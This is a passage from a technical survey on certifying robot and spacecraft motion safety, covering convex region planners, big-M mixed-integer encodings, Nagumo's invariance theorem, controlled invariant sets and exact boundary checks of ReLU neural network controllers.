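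With more joints, nobody can draw the edge lines, so the usual tools are the IRIS family of programs, which start from a collision-free configuration and grow a polytope around it, adding a flat cut wherever they find a collision. In the workspace, a flat cut can completely separate a convex region from a convex obstacle. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*, explain that this fails in joint space because the obstacle is generally not convex there, so parts of it can curve back around the cut and stay inside the region.

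The faster programs in the family therefore rely on random tests. By default, a region with more than 1 percent of its volume in collision is meant to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. About 300 collision-free samples in a row are enough to meet that limit. *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (2025) speeds up one of these programs with graphics processors, but the guarantee remains probabilistic.

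Xie and Alanwar measured how the remaining collisions affect planning. They built regions for a two-armed robot with 14 joints and sampled the overlaps between regions, where a path has to cross from one to the next, and found that 3.2 percent of the samples were in collision. They then used an existing planner to plan 29 pick-and-place motions through the regions. In 18 of them, the planner reported success even though its path took the arms through the shelves, by up to 91 mm.

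The error grows because the planner looks for the shortest path, and shortest paths run along the edges of the regions, where undetected collisions remain. In 14 dimensions, much of a region lies near its edge, so shrinking it by 5 percent in every direction removes 51 percent of its volume. Stricter acceptance tests failed because they broke the links between regions before they removed the collisions. Keeping the imperfect regions and checking the finished path worked. Given the distance from the arm to the nearest obstacle, a ball of configurations around the current one can be certified collision-free, and a chain of overlapping balls covers the path without gaps. On the same 29 tasks, the planner with this check returned no invalid path.

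Regions can also fail to connect. In *GCS-Bridging*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran four IRIS programs on one scene with a two-armed robot. Each produced 24 or 25 regions, which formed 6 to 18 separate groups depending on the program. The slowest program took more than eight hours and left 8 groups, while the fastest took just over two minutes and left 18. They then searched for collision-free paths between nearby regions in different groups and grew new regions along them, which joined everything into one group in all four cases. A missing link makes the planner miss a route, which is less serious for safety than a collision inside a supposedly free region, because such a collision makes a proof false.

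### Binary variables and a large constant

Mixed-integer programming can handle the OR without listing any pieces. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each face of the block gets a variable b that is 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

p1 ≥ 1 − M·b1
p1 ≤ −1 + M·b2
p2 ≥ 1 − M·b3
p2 ≤ −1 + M·b4
b1 + b2 + b3 + b4 ≤ 3

This is the "big-M" encoding. If b1 = 0, the first line requires the robot to be to the right of the block. If b1 = 1, it only requires p1 ≥ 1 − M, which should be no restriction. The last line forces at least one b to be 0, so the robot is on at least one safe side.

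M must be large enough that a switched-off line excludes no position in the room. The smallest possible p1 is −5, so the first line requires −5 ≥ 1 − M, which gives M ≥ 6. By symmetry, M = 6 works for all four lines. It also works for the enlarged block in the reduced room, because 1.3 + 4.7 = 6.

| Face | b = 0 | b = 1, M = 6 | b = 1, M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | p1 ≥ 1 | p1 ≥ −5 | p1 ≥ −3 |
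| Left | p1 ≤ −1 | p1 ≤ 5 | p1 ≤ 3 |
| Top | p2 ≥ 1 | p2 ≥ −5 | p2 ≥ −3 |
| Bottom | p2 ≤ −1 | p2 ≤ 5 | p2 ≤ 3 |

With M = 6, the switched-off lines coincide with the walls, but with M = 4 they cut off every position where |p1| or |p2| exceeds 3. A planner with M set too small loses some routes. The same mistake is much worse in a verifier. If the encoding describes the starting states and the solver searches them for one that leads to a collision, the search leaves out the outer part of the room, and the verifier may certify an unsafe controller.

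Too large an M causes a different problem. A solver usually begins by letting each b take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem without whole-number variables. With M = 6, setting all four b variables to 1/6 satisfies every constraint even with the robot at the centre of the block. The solver then has to branch. It fixes one variable at 0 and at 1, solves both versions, and continues, dropping a branch when its best possible value is worse than a solution already found. A larger M allows even smaller fractions to satisfy the constraints, and Garcia and colleagues note that the search generally gets longer.

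A very large M can even give wrong answers. Solvers treat a variable as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of one, often 0.00001. With M = 100,000, b = 0.00001 counts as 0 but still relaxes its line by 1, which is enough to let the robot into the middle of the block.

Garcia and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest possible M for each row, which a linear program can calculate. For a block covering 2 < p1 < 4, the row for the right face needs M = 9, while the one for the left face needs only M = 3.

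The main drawback is the number of binary variables. *Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) uses one for each face of each obstacle at each time step, so ten boxes in the plane over 20 steps need 800. *Trajectory planning with a dynamic obstacle clustering strategy using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2020) says that the computation becomes prohibitive with tens of obstacles, and proposes grouping obstacles into clusters and avoiding the clusters instead. Clustering is another over-approximation, because it also excludes the gaps between obstacles in the same cluster.

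Stoican and colleagues reduce the number of binary variables by giving each face its own combination of zeros and ones, so two variables are enough for the block's four faces and three for up to eight. Reiter and colleagues instead use one variable per convex piece, and exactly one piece must be active at a time. They keep the number down by ruling out pieces the drone cannot reach in time, allowing moves only between neighbouring pieces, and choosing a piece only every few steps.

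However, fewer binary variables do not guarantee a faster solution. Garcia and colleagues planned up to 25 footsteps for a walking robot in 69 scenes. With three obstacles, their encoding used 241 binary variables on average, compared with 496 for big-M. Their encoding also has the tightest possible relaxation for the choice of region, but it hit the five-minute limit in 55 scenes, compared with 12 for big-M. In a handful of cases, their encoding was 40 to 50 percent faster. They suspect that the solver's built-in heuristics favour big-M.

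No encoding removes the worst-case difficulty. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) points out that assigning parts of a trajectory to convex regions is NP-hard, so exact methods are practical only for small instances. The survey *Mixed-integer programming in motion planning*, however, reports that faster computers and better theory have persuaded researchers to use these methods, which they were reluctant to do in the early 2000s.

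The inequalities apply only at the chosen times, so the robot can still cross an obstacle between them. *Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Control Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* suggests adding more avoidance times. If the robot moves in a straight line between samples, an exact remedy is to require each pair of successive positions to be on the safe side of the same face, which keeps the whole segment on that side. This rules out the earlier jump from (−1.05, 0.85) to (−0.85, 1.05), because the first point is only to the left of the block and the second is only above it.

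### One half-space per time step

A planner that cannot afford binary variables can choose a side in advance. For a spherical obstacle with centre c and radius R, it picks a direction n of length 1 and requires

n·(p − c) ≥ R.

The left-hand side is never larger than the distance from p to c, so every position that satisfies this inequality is outside the sphere. The inequality defines a supporting half-space, whose boundary plane just touches the obstacle. A single row replaces the OR, which makes the problem convex again, but this row also excludes the many safe positions behind the plane.

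Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, use this method to produce training data for a neural network that docks a spacecraft. The craft must stay outside a sphere of radius 5 m and finish at a point 3 m beyond its surface. It starts 40 to 110 m away on the opposite side of the sphere from this target, so a straight path would pass through the sphere. The manoeuvre has 240 steps of 10 seconds. At each step, the vector n points from the centre of the sphere towards the craft's position on the current trial trajectory, and the inequality includes a small extra margin. A convex program then finds the trajectory with the least control effort, which becomes the next trial. After a few rounds, the path curves smoothly around the sphere and stays close to it.

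The result depends on the first trial. If the first trial in our room is the straight line from (−3, 0) to (3, 0), the half-spaces require p1 ≤ −1 while the trial is to the left of the centre and p1 ≥ 1 afterwards. The robot would then have to jump 2 units in one step. A trial that bends above the block gives a workable path above it, but later rounds may never switch to a path below, even if it is shorter. If the path above is blocked further on, the method can fail even though a safe path exists.

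The network collided even though its training data contained no collisions, because optimal detours run right along the sphere and a small imitation error is enough to enter it. Jain and Linares found that even well-trained networks cut into the sphere unless a filter, using a half-space of the same kind, corrected their commands. With the filter, the final controller stayed outside on every training seed they tested. They describe the filter as a soft assurance and do not claim a guarantee.

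The choice of half-space also affects how well a robot moves. A common rule places the plane at right angles to the shortest line between robot and obstacle. Ramachandiran and Kalaimani tested this rule in 250 simulated scenes with a double-integrator robot. The robot ran out of time in 17.2 percent of them, because planes chosen this way tend to block the way forward. At each step, their own method picks the planes that change the robot's intended command the least.

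The smallest correction can be found without checking every combination of candidate planes. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of obstacles, and ten obstacles with 20 planes each give about ten trillion. But the command is two-dimensional, so at most two constraints determine the smallest correction, and it is enough to check the corrections that come from one or two constraints. In this case there are at most 18,601. With 16 obstacles, a step took 42 milliseconds, compared with 253 for a general-purpose solver, which could also get stuck in a worse solution. The guarantee covers one step at a time, so the robot can still steer into a dead end.

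*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) replaces the list of obstacles with one obstacle-free convex polytope, which a program computes around the robot from sensor data. The controller keeps the robot's whole outline inside this polytope. This is an inclusion constraint, so all the methods for polytopes apply. However, the robot must stay on one side of every nearby obstacle until the program computes a new polytope.

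### Non-convexity without obstacles

The set of allowed inputs can also have holes. A drone's rotors cannot produce less than a certain minimum thrust, so the total thrust must stay between two limits. In the simplified model that Reiter and colleagues use for planning, the allowed accelerations lie between two spheres. They fill the hole in the same way as above, by replacing the inner sphere with a half-space that sets a lower limit on vertical acceleration. This rules out some manoeuvres the drone could perform, such as flying with its thrust pointing down. In one example, *Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses binary variables to model a circular dead zone in the input, as it does for obstacles.

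A rule with an "if" is also an OR. "If p1 is above 0, the speed v must be at most 1" means p1 ≤ 0 or v ≤ 1. A robot may be at p1 = 0 with speed 2, or at p1 = 2 with speed 1, but not at the midpoint, p1 = 1 with speed 1.5.

Non-convexity can also come from dynamics that switch between formulas, as they do under a ReLU controller. Suppose a closed loop with one state moves from x to |x|, which two ReLU units can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the next state must lie in the half-space of values at least 1, the current state must lie in one of two separate pieces, x ≥ 1 or x ≤ −1. A verifier that works backwards from a convex set can therefore arrive at a non-convex one even when there are no obstacles.

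## The boundary condition, and which part of a safe set can be held

A state that moves continuously can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. So to prove that the robot stays in the room and out of the block, it should be enough to check its velocity along the walls and the faces of the block, not on the open floor between them. Mitio Nagumo proved a theorem to this effect in 1942. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) notes that many other mathematicians later found it independently.

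### Nagumo's theorem

Suppose a closed loop follows x' = f(x), where f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state the velocity changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Then a closed set S is forward invariant if and only if the velocity does not point out of S at any boundary point.

Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, use a limit to express the condition that the velocity f(x) does not point out of S. The distance from x + εf(x) to S, divided by ε, must tend to zero as ε does. A short step along the velocity may therefore land outside S, but only by a distance that is negligible compared with the step's length. The directions that satisfy this condition at x form the tangent cone of S at x, which contains every direction if x is an interior point.

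On the unit disc, for example, the rotation x1' = −x2, x2' = x1 has velocity (−1, 0) at the point (0, 1), which is tangent to the circle. A step of length ε along this velocity ends about ε²/2 outside the disc, so the ratio of that distance to the step length is about ε/2, which tends to zero. The rotation also satisfies the condition at every other boundary point, so the disc is forward invariant. A constant velocity of (−1, 0) satisfies the condition at (0, 1) too, but violates it at boundary points just to the left, where the velocity has an outward component.

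Each assumption matters:

- **The set must be closed.** The set x < 1 does not contain its boundary point, so a test on its own points finds nothing wrong with x' = 1, which carries the state out. The room is closed because the robot may touch the walls and the block.
- **Solutions must be unique**, which the Lipschitz condition guarantees. Under x' = 3x^(2/3), the velocity at 0 is zero, so the set x ≤ 0 passes. One solution stays at 0 forever, but x = t³ also solves the equation and leaves. Nagumo's original theorem covers such cases with a weaker conclusion, that at least one solution stays. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* calls a set with this property viable. ReLU networks are always Lipschitz, because they are continuous and have finitely many slopes.
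- **A function that describes the set must not be flat at the boundary.** If S is the set where h(x) ≥ 0, a common shortcut is to check that h does not decrease where h = 0. Konda and colleagues give the counterexample h = x³ with x' = −1. The rate of change of h is −3x², which is zero at the boundary, yet the state leaves. The shortcut is valid if the gradient of h is never zero on the boundary, as is always true of a flat face.

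The theorem allows velocities that meet its condition with no margin, such as the two-unit network's zero velocity at the right-hand wall, where a slight outward drift can push the state out of the set. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a strict version, which replaces the tangent cone with a smaller cone of directions that still lead into the set when changed slightly. The resulting invariance survives sufficiently small perturbations.

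### Faces and corners

On a face a·x = b, a step ε in direction v changes a·x by ε(a·v). The step stays on the right side if a·v ≤ 0. Rows that hold with room to spare impose nothing, because a short enough step cannot use up the slack. At a corner of a convex polytope, several rows hold with equality, and the velocity must satisfy the condition for all of them. For an obstacle, the sign changes and "and" becomes "or":

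| Position | Condition on the velocity |
|---|---|
| Right-hand wall, p1 = 5 | p1' ≤ 0 |
| Corner of the room, (5, 5) | p1' ≤ 0 and p2' ≤ 0 |
| Right face of the block, p1 = 1 | p1' ≥ 0 |
| Top face of the block, p2 = 1 | p2' ≥ 0 |
| Corner of the block, (1, 1) | p1' ≥ 0 or p2' ≥ 0 |

Combining conditions row by row is always correct for linear inequalities, but Ghorbal and Sogokon warn that intersections of curved sets need care. Two discs of radius 1, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), intersect only at the origin. There, the left disc requires x1' ≤ 0 and the right one requires x1' ≥ 0. The velocity (0, 1) satisfies both conditions, but any movement from the origin leaves the intersection.

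When the dynamics are polynomial and the set is defined by polynomial inequalities joined by "and" and "or", invariance can be decided without tangent cones. One procedure looks for states from which the trajectory leaves the set immediately, using higher derivatives where the first is zero, and splits the set's formula into simpler parts. It was much faster than an earlier procedure on sets with a complicated logical structure, such as those that obstacles produce.

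### Why a continuous controller must satisfy both inequalities

Near the block's corner at (1, 1), the safe positions are those with p1 ≥ 1 or p2 ≥ 1. A short step from the corner in direction v is safe if v1 ≥ 0 or v2 ≥ 0, so the tangent cone contains three quarters of all directions. Considered alone, the corner is less restrictive than either face, where the tangent cone contains half of all directions.

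A continuous controller cannot use this extra freedom. At the point (1, 1 − ε) on the right face, the velocity must satisfy v1 ≥ 0. As ε shrinks to zero, this velocity approaches the velocity at the corner. A limit of non-negative numbers is non-negative, so v1 ≥ 0 at the corner too. The points (1 − ε, 1) on the top face give v2 ≥ 0 by the same argument. The velocity at the corner must therefore satisfy both inequalities, which leaves only a quarter of the directions.

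Suppose we want the robot to circle the block anticlockwise while touching it. It must move straight up along the right face, so v1 = 0 there, and straight left along the top face, so v2 = 0 there. By continuity, both components are zero at the corner, so the robot slows as it approaches the corner and never gets round it. To keep moving, it has to leave the face before the corner and take a wider turn.

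This limiting argument is an instance of a general theorem. A direction is in the Clarke tangent cone at a point if, for every sequence in the set converging to that point, there are tangent directions along the sequence that converge to it. *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020) proves this description for closed sets in finite dimensions. *Projected Dynamical Systems on Irregular, Non-Euclidean Domains for Nonlinear Optimization* (2018) calls a set Clarke regular where this cone equals the ordinary tangent cone. Convex sets are regular everywhere, so taking limits along the walls at (5, 5) rules out no further directions. Our safe set fails to be regular only at the block's corners.

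For a continuous controller, a check that covers every face including its endpoints therefore needs no separate rule for corners. Jouret and colleagues use this form of the condition in the network-checking algorithm that the next section describes. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) also uses the tangent cone to design a controller, which combines a mode for reaching the target with a mode for avoiding obstacles.

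### A box that no controller can hold

So far the controller has been given. If the designer can still choose it, each boundary point needs at least one admissible input that produces a velocity not pointing out of the set, but sometimes no such input exists.

*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) gives an example with the one-dimensional double integrator, x1' = x2 and x2' = u, where x1 is the position and x2 the velocity. Let the specification be the box |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. At the state (1, 1), the position is at its limit and increasing at rate 1. The input changes only the velocity, so no input, however large, can keep the state in the box. The same happens at every point on the right-hand side of the box where x2 is positive. A smaller box around the origin has the same problem.

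Adding the constraint |x1 + x2| ≤ 1 cuts off the two bad corners and leaves a hexagon with vertices (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). With the controller u = −2x1 − 3x2, it is forward invariant. By symmetry, we need to check only three of the six faces:

| Face | Where it lies | Rate of change of the limited quantity |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x2 from −1 to 0 | x1' = x2, at most 0 |
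| x2 = 1 | x1 from −1 to 0 | x2' = −2x1 − 3, between −3 and −1 |
| x1 + x2 = 1 | x1 from 0 to 1 | x2 + u = −2(x1 + x2) = −2 |

None of the rates is positive, so no velocity points out of the set. Harapanahalli and Coogan's program gives the same result using interval bounds. On the slanted face, its upper bound on the rate is −4/3, which is weaker than the exact −2 but still sufficient.

The hexagon has area 3, compared with 4 for the box. The controller uses inputs of up to 3 in the hexagon, and with inputs of that size a controller can hold a larger set, since the largest controlled invariant subset of the box has area about 3.89. The hexagon is still much larger than the set given by an older method, which changes to coordinates in which the closed loop splits into independent parts and takes a box there. This box is a parallelogram in the original coordinates, and the largest one that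 fits inside |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1 has area 0.5.

Harapanahalli and Coogan used the same kind of hexagon for each vehicle in a simulated platoon. They trained a shared neural network controller with a certified invariant polytope for up to 28 vehicles (56 states in total).

### Braking limits

For a robot with bounded acceleration, |u| ≤ a, the largest set it can hold in front of a wall has a simple formula. Under full braking from speed v, the speed after t seconds is v − at. The robot stops after v/a seconds and covers a distance of v²/(2a). To stop before the wall at p = 5, it needs

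p + v²/(2a) ≤ 5 for v > 0.

If v ≤ 0, it needs only p ≤ 5. With a = 1 and v = 2, the limit is p ≤ 3.

The robot can hold this set by Nagumo's condition. The left-hand side changes at the rate v + vu/a = v(1 + u/a). On the boundary, with v > 0, this rate must be at most zero, so u ≤ −a. The only admissible input is full braking, u = −a, which keeps the state on the boundary until the robot stops at the wall.

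Just beyond the boundary, full braking is not enough, so no controller can hold a larger set. On the boundary, the robot must brake fully whenever v > 0. Taking the limit as v falls to zero, a continuous controller must also command u = −a at (5, 0), even though the robot is at rest at the wall and could safely stay there with u = 0.

A polytope inside this set may be impossible to hold. The row p + v ≤ 5 from the section on polytopes is an inner approximation of the braking limit for speeds up to 2. On the face p + v = 5, the sum p + v changes at the rate v + u, so at v = 2 the robot would need u ≤ −2 to stay inside, but it can brake no harder than u = −1. It can still stop before the wall, but it leaves the polytope on the way.

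A robot can hold a face p + cv = d only at speeds up to ca. To cover speeds up to 2 with a single row and a = 1, we need p + 2v ≤ 5, which allows only p ≤ 1 at full speed. At that speed, the two rows p + v ≤ 5 and p + 2v ≤ 6 allow p ≤ 2, four suitably chosen rows allow p ≤ 2.5, and the curve allows p ≤ 3. A designer who replaces a curved limit with flat ones therefore has to check both that the new faces lie inside the old limit and that the robot can hold them.

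### Computing the largest controlled invariant subset

For most systems there is no such formula, and a program has to compute the set. The standard method works in discrete time, where checking the boundary is not enough because the state can jump over it. Let X be the set of allowed states, and let pre(R) be the set of states from which some admissible input puts the next state in R. The program starts with R0 = X and repeats

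R(i+1) = pre(R(i)) ∩ X.

R1 contains the allowed states from which a controller can satisfy the constraints for one more step, R2 those from which it can do so for two, and so on. In *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2016) trace this iteration to Bertsekas in 1972. For linear systems with closed and bounded constraint sets, these sets shrink towards the largest controlled invariant subset.

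In this example, one coordinate of the double integrator has position |p| ≤ 5, velocity |v| ≤ 2, input |u| ≤ 1 and a time step of one second. The next position is p + v + u/2 and the next velocity is v + u. Near the upper position limit, p = 5, the best input is full braking, u = −1.

1. The next position must be at most 5. With u = −1, this gives p + v ≤ 5.5.
2. The next state must also satisfy the new row, so (p + v − 0.5) + (v − 1) ≤ 5.5, or p + 2v ≤ 7.
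3. The same calculation gives p + 3v ≤ 9.5. This row is redundant, because p + 2v ≤ 7 and v ≤ 2 already imply p + 3v ≤ 9.

The left-hand wall gives the mirror images of these rows. The third pass changes nothing, so the iteration has found the exact answer.

At v = 2 the result is p ≤ 3, as in continuous time. But at v = 0.5 it allows p = 5, while the braking limit allows only p = 4.875. A robot that starts at the wall with this speed and brakes fully returns to p = 5 after one second, but in between it goes up to 0.125 past the wall. The set therefore still needs a margin for the motion between samples.

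The program can stop when two consecutive iterates are equal. Because the sets never grow, checking that R(i) lies inside R(i+1) is enough. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves that, for uncertain linear systems without a control input, the iteration reaches the exact set after finitely many steps if and only if this inclusion holds at some step.

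The iteration may never terminate. Suppose x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 2. A state can reach |x| ≤ r in one step if |x| ≤ (r + 1)/2, so the successive limits on |x| are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. None of these intervals is controlled invariant. From x = 1.125, for example, the best input leads to 1.25, then 1.5, then 2, then 3. Stopping early therefore gives an interval close to the invariant set |x| ≤ 1, but no controller can keep the state inside it from every starting point.

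Termination is easier to guarantee once the controller is fixed. Wang, Jungers and Ong (2019), in *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems*, review the case of a stable linear closed loop whose bounded constraint set has the origin in its interior. Every trajectory converges to the origin, so after some number of steps the constraints always hold and later steps add no new restrictions. With linear constraints, the stopping test requires solving a few linear programs. With non-convex constraints, the test becomes a hard optimisation problem, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a stricter test that is easier to compute. If the constraints are smooth enough, their method still finds the exact set in finitely many steps.

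When the program must also choose inputs, Rungger and Tabuada cite a guarantee for controllable linear systems without disturbances. It requires the state and input constraints to be finite unions of boxes in suitable coordinates. Rotating a constraint or adding a disturbance can remove the guarantee.

They offer two ways to stop early. The first produces a slightly larger set, which a controller can hold if the limits on the state and the input are relaxed by a small amount δ. The user can make δ as small as they like, but a smaller δ takes more iterations.

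The second is meant to give a slightly smaller set that respects the original limits. Each pass requires the next state to lie in R(i) with a margin of ρ, and the iteration stops when every point of R(i) is within ρ of R(i+1). If the sets are convex, R(i+1) is then controlled invariant. Rungger and Tabuada state the result for non-convex sets as well, but their proof cancels the margin from both sides of an inclusion, which is valid only for convex sets. If R(i+1) has a small hole, enlarging the set by ρ fills the hole, so the stopping test does not detect it. With obstacles, a program should therefore check directly that R(i+1) lies inside pre(R(i+1)).

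Another option is to start from a small controlled invariant set, such as a state where the robot can rest, and grow it backwards. Houska and colleagues point out that every iterate is controlled invariant, so the program can stop at any time with a usable set. For a convex constraint set with the origin in its interior and no disturbance, the iterates approach the largest controlled invariant set. With obstacles, they may miss part of it. If a partition divides the room in two and the program starts from a resting place on the left, it never finds the states on the right, although a robot there could stay safe indefinitely. Starting from all resting positions solves this particular problem.

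### How obstacles multiply the pieces

The robot can brake or go around an obstacle, whereas it can only brake in front of a wall. Suppose the double-integrator robot is one unit to the left of the block, at p1 = −2, and moves right at speed 2 with no sideways velocity. It can accelerate at up to 1 in each coordinate. It needs two units to stop, so even under full braking it will reach p1 = −1 after about 0.59 seconds. In that time it can move about 0.17 units sideways, so it can pass above or below the block if |p2| is at least about 0.83. At this p1 and velocity, the positions from which it can stay safe form two separate pieces.

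The backward iteration must track all such choices. The room with one block is a union of four convex pieces. Without disturbances, pre(A ∪ B) is the union of pre(A) and pre(B), so the program can process each piece separately and then intersect each result with each of the four pieces of X. Each resulting polytope corresponds to one sequence of pieces that the robot visits, such as left, left, above. There are up to 16 sequences after one pass, 64 after two and 4,096 after five. Many sequences are impossible, and the polytopes for others overlap, but finding out which takes further computation.

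Disturbances make it harder still, because the possible next states may be spread over two pieces, which the program cannot treat separately. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (2022) shows that with switching dynamics each iterate remains a finite union of polyhedra, but the union runs over every combination of an affine piece of the dynamics and a piece of the previous set.

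The number of half-spaces does not always grow as fast as in the worst case. Rungger and Tabuada saw no exponential increase when they computed the set for a rotorcraft with two position and two velocity coordinates and 0, 5 or 10 rectangular obstacles. One run with five obstacles and a moderate disturbance stopped after three passes. The craft's slow speed probably helped, because few constraints beyond its stopping time can matter. At its top speed of 0.5, with an acceleration limit of 0.17, it can stop in about 2.9 seconds, which is slightly longer than one time step of 2.6 seconds.

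Other methods give up part of the largest set to avoid the growth. *Controlled invariant sets* (2021) describes a smaller set implicitly, through conditions on future states, and uses binary variables to assign each of those states to a convex piece. In its test, a vehicle mapped obstacles with a laser scanner as it moved. The growing list of pieces slowed the program, so it kept only the ten largest boxes at each step. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) does the heavy computation in advance. It divides the region into polytopes that meet along shared faces, and builds an overall safe set from the invariant sets of simpler regions. If all the polytopes are boxes, the program needs to compute only a few basic shapes, which it then scales and moves into place.

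### Keep-in and keep-out zones in orbit

Dunlap and colleagues studied a spacecraft inspection problem in which each inspector must stay between 10 m and 1,000 m from its target. Like Hobbs and colleagues, they use "safe set" to mean a forward invariant subset of the states that satisfy the rules.

A 12 kg inspector with 1 N of thrust along each axis can accelerate at 0.083 m/s². In the worst case, its orbital motion works against the thruster, which leaves about 0.078 m/s² for braking. For the outer limit, the safe set requires

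outward speed ≤ √(2a × remaining distance),

which is the braking limit from above, solved for the speed. At 1 m/s, the craft needs 6.4 m to stop, so it must start braking by 993.6 m. The same formula applies to the inner limit, with the inward speed and the distance beyond 10 m. When two inspectors approach each other, the 2 becomes a 4 because both can brake.

Some rules need no correction, such as the speed limit from the docking example, which is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s per metre of distance. A craft approaching at the limit must slow down as the limit falls, and its thruster must also overcome the orbital motion. This takes at most about 0.008 m/s² in total, a tenth of what the thruster provides, so a controller can hold the rule as written. The rule also makes the inner zone easier to respect, because a craft close to 10 m and moving at the permitted speed needs only about 0.3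 m to stop.

The cone that protects the sensors from the Sun is different because it rotates around the target about once every 100 minutes. Its side moves at about 1 m/s at 1,000 m from the target, which is also the craft's speed limit along each axis. Standing still is therefore not a safe fallback, so the braking limit uses the craft's speed relative to the cone.

A controller that can hold each constraint separately may be unable to hold them all together. An aircraft with a minimum speed of 1 can obey that limit by not slowing down, and can avoid a wall by braking, but it cannot do both indefinitely. Dunlap and colleagues found a similar conflict when they simulated five inspector craft from 2,000 random starting configurations, for 500 seconds each. A safety filter that controlled all five craft together satisfied every constraint in every run. When each craft had its own filter, 9.05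 percent of the runs failed. All the failures involved an extra rule that no inspector may have the Sun in view if it turns to look at another inspector. The braking formula for this rule assumed that each craft could always use its full acceleration, but a craft also responding to another constraint could not. Without the extra rule, the separate filters succeeded in every run.

They left the limit on total fuel use out of the safe set because enforcing it could prevent the craft from satisfying the other constraints. Instead, a backup controller takes over before the craft reaches that limit and steers it into an elliptical path around the target that it can follow without its thrusters. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use such paths as the small invariant set to which the craft can always return, because methods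 for computing the full safe set generally do not scale to complex systems.

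## Checking a neural network controller along the boundary

By Nagumo's theorem, a continuous controller keeps the robot in the room and out of the block exactly when the velocity never points out of the safe set on a wall or a face of the block. Checking this condition takes only a short calculation for a controller with a single formula, such as u = −2x1 − 3x2. A neural network may use hundreds of formulas along the same boundary. A program can find all of them, which gives an exact answer, or it can bound the network's output on each face, which is faster but sometimes inconclusive.

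### Cutting the network into affine pieces

Jouret and colleagues give an exact method for linear systems, x' = Ax + Bu, controlled by a network of ReLU or other piecewise affine units. A unit in the first layer switches along the straight line across the room where its weighted sum is zero. A later unit's switching line can bend, because its input depends on which earlier units are on.

Suppose the first layer computes h1 = max(0, p1) and h2 = max(0, p2), and a unit in the second layer computes max(0, h1 + h2 − 2).

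| Part of the room | Sum inside the second-layer unit | Where that unit switches |
|---|---|---|
| p1 > 0, p2 > 0 | p1 + p2 − 2 | p1 + p2 = 2 |
| p1 > 0, p2 < 0 | p1 − 2 | p1 = 2 |
| p1 < 0, p2 > 0 | p2 − 2 | p2 = 2 |
| p1 < 0, p2 < 0 | −2 | nowhere |

The first layer cuts the room into four pieces, and the second cuts three of them in two, so there are seven in total.

The program follows the same order. It starts with the whole room and cuts it along the first layer's lines. In each resulting piece, every unit of the next layer has a single affine formula, which the program gets from the unit's value and gradient at one interior point. It then cuts only that piece along the new lines. If a piece touches neither a wall nor an obstacle, the program can drop it before cutting it further, because the boundary check will never use it.

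### Why a few points are enough

Within piece j, the closed loop has the form x' = A_j x + b_j. On a wall a·x = b, the outward speed a·(A_j x + b_j) is an affine function of x. The part of the wall that lies in piece j is a polytope, so each of its points is a weighted average of its vertices, and the outward speed there is the same weighted average of the speeds at the vertices. Checking the vertices is therefore an exact test. If none of the speeds there is positive, the robot cannot leave through that part of the wall. If one of them is positive, that vertex is a counterexample.

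Checking only the corners of the room would not be enough. Suppose the network outputs u1 = 1 − max(0, p2) − max(0, −p2), which equals 1 − |p2|. At both ends of the right-hand wall, u1 is −4 and the robot moves inward, but at (5, 0) it is +1 and the robot goes through the wall. The units switch at p2 = 0, so the test splits the wall there, checks (5, 0) as a vertex, and finds the violation.

For an obstacle, the row a points into free space, so the inequality reverses to a·(A_j x + b_j) ≥ 0. The two-unit network from the first section, which drives the robot to the right, passes on all four walls and on three faces of the block. On the block's left face, a = (−1, 0) and the velocity is (1, 0), so the product is −1 and the test fails.

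The check correctly fails for the whole safe set of area 96, but the network does keep the robot safe in a part of area 88, as the first section showed. To prove that, the user has to propose the smaller set, for example by treating the strip to the left of the block as part of the obstacle. The enlarged obstacle, −6 < p1 < 1 and |p2| < 1, passes the check on every face inside the room. It has to extend past the wall at p1 = −5, because otherwise the points on the wall would remain in the set and the robot would move from them into the strip.

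If two obstacles overlap, part of a face of one lies inside the other and is not on the boundary of the safe set. A program has to leave that part out, or it may reject a safe controller.

### How long the exact check takes

Jouret and colleagues timed the method on their robot in the room with two obstacles. They trained its network by reinforcement learning. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. They measured the effect of dimension on a row of wagons connected by springs and dampers, where each wagon adds two dimensions, its position and its velocity. All the times below come from a dual-core laptop from 2016.

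| System | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | State dimension | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 of 16 | 32 | 2 | 125 | 28 s |
| Robot | 2 of 128 | 256 | 2 | 973 | 1,263 s |
| Robot | 8 of 32 | 256 | 2 | 862 | 1,185 s |
| Robot | 2 of 256 | 512 | 2 | 1,835 | 4,541 s |
| Wagons | 2 of 8 | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6 s |
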